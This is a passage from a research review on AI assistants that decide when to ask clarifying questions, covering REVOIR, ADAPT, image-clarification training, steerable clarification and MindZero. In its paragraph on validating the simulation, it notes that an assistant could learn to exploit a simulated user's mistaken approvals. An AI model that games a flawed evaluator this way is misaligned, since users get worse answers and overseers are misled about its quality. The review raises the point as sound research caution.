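| Information gain | 2.0 | 0.53 | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.56 |

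An assistant that saw the reference answer and reworded it scored only 0.62, so there was little room to improve. When the first answer was final, REVOIR closed about a third of the gap between answering immediately and this near-ideal score. The prompted assistant did as well but asked twice as many questions, so for this model REVOIR's main benefit was saving the user effort.

REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible. With the largest word budget, its questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6, and its total, counting both questions and corrections, was 3.9. The information-gain version went from 9.1 questions to a total of 10.2. With the smallest budget, shown in the table, REVOIR's questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but the added corrections raised its total slightly.

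REVOIR's advantage in quality was clearer with Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini. It scored higher than every version of the prompted assistant, which rarely asked questions. Having GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer didn't reliably help. Beyond a low level of reasoning effort, it asked very few questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer. All the models tested were older or smaller, so the most capable assistants may behave differently.

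REVOIR needs more computation than the prompted assistant. With Llama-3.1-8B and the smallest budget, it processed about four times as much text. The pattern of results stayed much the same when the simulated user was inattentive and answered a fifth of the questions with a useless reply such as "I don't remember exactly". REVOIR's own model of the user didn't account for such replies.

People took part only in checking the simulation. When they preferred one of two answers, they agreed with the judge's scores in 41 of 57 cases. They also agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations. People would have rejected the final answer in 15 of the 89 conversations, but the simulated user had accepted it in 7 of those 15. The sample is small, but an assistant could learn to exploit this kind of error if its reward depended on the simulated user's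 approval.

### Cooking to somebody's taste

The second experiment used ADAPT, a simulated household in which an assistant does cooking tasks such as making an omelet for breakfast. The user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and the score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before making a plan, while the other methods could ask as they went along.

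REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when its prompts included examples of other users' preferences. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask useful questions on this benchmark satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Always asking did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR.

The 59% is for users whose preferences were among the examples, so the 56% for new users is the better guide. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of new users' preferences, roughly the same as always asking, with one eleventh of the questions. Careful reasoning about questions therefore helped even without examples, and knowing what other users had wanted helped further. In an assistance game, those examples improve the prior.

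Both REVOIR and the fine-tuned model used Llama-3.1-70B, so a stronger language model doesn't explain the difference. However, the fine-tuned model and the other methods compared with REVOIR did not consider the downside of asking, which makes the comparison of question counts less impressive. The users were also simulated, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call tests with real users an important next step.

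### Training an assistant to ask

REVOIR repeats its calculation for every decision. An alternative is to train the assistant to make asking good questions part of its policy. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) did this for image generation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*.

They started with long, detailed descriptions of images. A language model broke each description into separate details, such as the color of a car. The researchers hid some of the details and had a language model turn the rest into a short request. A simulated user could see the full description but answered only what the assistant asked, and in some conversations it ran out of patience. When the questions ended, the assistant wrote its own description y for the image generator, and received the share of the hidden details that it had recovered:

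u(y) = Σ wᵢ χᵢ(y) / Σ wᵢ

Both sums run over the hidden details. χᵢ(y) is 1 if the assistant's description gets detail i right and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the detail's importance. If all details count equally, getting three of four right gives 0.75.

When the assistant may get only a few replies, this reward trains it to ask about the details that matter most. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalog, the wood of the table matters more than the food. The assistant has to predict this without knowing which details are missing.

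Pranav M R and colleagues call this a value-of-information problem, but it has all the parts of an assistance game. The missing details are θ, the reward depends on them, and the human's policy is fixed, so training optimizes the assistant toward a best response to the simulated user. The method can work only as well as the list of details because, as with the landlord email, the assistant gains nothing by asking about something the description leaves out.

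Unlike REVOIR, this assistant was also tested with real people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants used image assistants to try to match reference images in 456 sessions. With the trained assistant, their images matched significantly better, and they answered significantly fewer questions and spent less time. This is good evidence that practice with simulated users can carry over to people. But the participants were reproducing a given image, much as the Minecraft players copied a blueprint, so the study doesn't show how well the assistant helps somebody who is still deciding what they want.

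Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, gave the assistant a third option besides guessing and asking. It could also answer several interpretations at once. One of their examples asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. The simulated user knew which interpretation was correct, and the reward for a conversation was

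accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the assistant sees α and β at the start. Suppose guessing directly would give an average accuracy of 50, and asking a question would raise it to 80. Asking is better than guessing if α is below 30. If listing both answers would also raise accuracy to 80 but take 20 more words, listing is better than guessing if β is below 1.5. β might be low on a large screen, while someone listening to the answer in a car might want it to be high. Penalizing length also addresses the fault in the film experiment, where the assistant could list every actor without penalty.

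Berant and colleagues sampled many conversations for each question and found the sequence of choices, such as asking and then answering, that scored best on average across the interpretations. They then fine-tuned the assistant on the best conversations that followed this sequence. Training on the highest-scoring conversations overall would have rewarded lucky guesses, since an assistant that guessed "men's team" would get full marks whenever the user happened to mean the men. The trained assistant adjusted to the costs, including costs it had never seen, while prompted models failed to adjust even when they reasoned step by step.

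This setup is also effectively an assistance game. The paper's title refers to self-play, but only the assistant learns, so it is again trained to find a best response to a fixed simulated user.

By contrast, the reward in *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) doesn't depend on the user's goal or on whether the task succeeds. The paper trained an assistant for tasks such as booking a restaurant. A language model judged whether the assistant's questions were relevant, clear and specific, and the assistant earned a further reward for using the right format. Success on a standard set of such tasks still rose from about 26% to 46%, so rewarding good questions can be useful in practice. But this method only resembles an assistance game. The reward doesn't directly discourage well-phrased questions whose answers wouldn't change what the assistant does, and it again depends on a judge's opinion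 of what the assistant says.

### Inferring the goal without asking

Sometimes an assistant can find out what someone wants by watching. *MindZero* trains a language model to do this from recorded behavior, without anyone labeling the true goals. After each action, the model lists several possible goals m and gives each a probability q. Its reward is

Σ q(m) log[ P(actions | m) P(m) ] − Σ q(m) log q(m)

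The first sum is high when the likely goals explain the person's actions and are plausible to begin with. The second part rewards the model for keeping several possibilities open. Without the plausibility term P(m), the model could score well by guessing a goal that includes every object in the house, since nearly any action would then fit.

Suppose two goals are equally plausible at first, and the observed actions have probability 0.6 under one and 0.2 under the other. Bayes' rule then gives the goals probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Reporting these probabilities earns a reward of about −0.92, while claiming certainty about the more likely goal earns −1.20. The reward is highest when the model reports the Bayesian belief. Without the second part of the reward, claiming certainty would be the best choice.

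In a simulated household, the trained model sped up tasks by 19.1%, compared with 2.3% before training. Removing the part of the reward that keeps possibilities open cut the gain to 5.2%, which supports the case for an assistant that remains uncertain. In a study with 12 people, the gain was 19.7%. Gemini-3-Flash, a much larger model, reached 23.4% without this training, but the difference was not statistically significant.

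*MindZero* handles the inference half of an assistance game. It trains a model to explain what people do, and a separate planner from earlier research decides how to help. The model therefore gets no reward for gathering useful information and never has to choose between asking a question and acting. Its inferences also depend on the planner or language model that estimates P(actions | m), so it needs assumptions about how people pursue their goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would predict.

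### Looking more than one question ahead

REVOIR weighs questions against actions, but it assumes it will act after one reply, which can make it act too early. Suppose someone asks for a birthday cake. They want either chocolate or lemon, with or without nuts, and all four combinations are equally likely. The right cake is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a plain sponge is worth 0.6 whatever they wanted. Each question subtracts 0.1.

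After one question, two cakes remain possible, so choosing between them is worth 0.5. The plain sponge is still better, so the question seems only to reduce the reward by 0.1. An assistant that looks only one question ahead therefore bakes the sponge without asking and gets 0.6. If it asked about both the flavor and the nuts, it would get 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

AssistanceZero can search several steps ahead, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that no existing solver for assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can be applied to goals and messages in natural language. Unlike in Minecraft, the possible moves in a conversation can't all be listed, and a goal written in words doesn't divide neatly into cells.

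REVOIR avoids the problem by sampling a few possibilities. With five questions and five possible intents, it simulates 25 replies before each decision. Looking three questions ahead this way would require simulating 25³ = 15,625 sequences of questions and replies. A tree search could concentrate on the most promising sequences, and the assistant could then train on the search's choices, as AssistanceZero does. None of these conversational systems both plans ahead and learns from its plans. REVOIR only plans, while the assistants of Pranav M R and colleagues and of Berant and colleagues learn from complete conversations without searching ahead.
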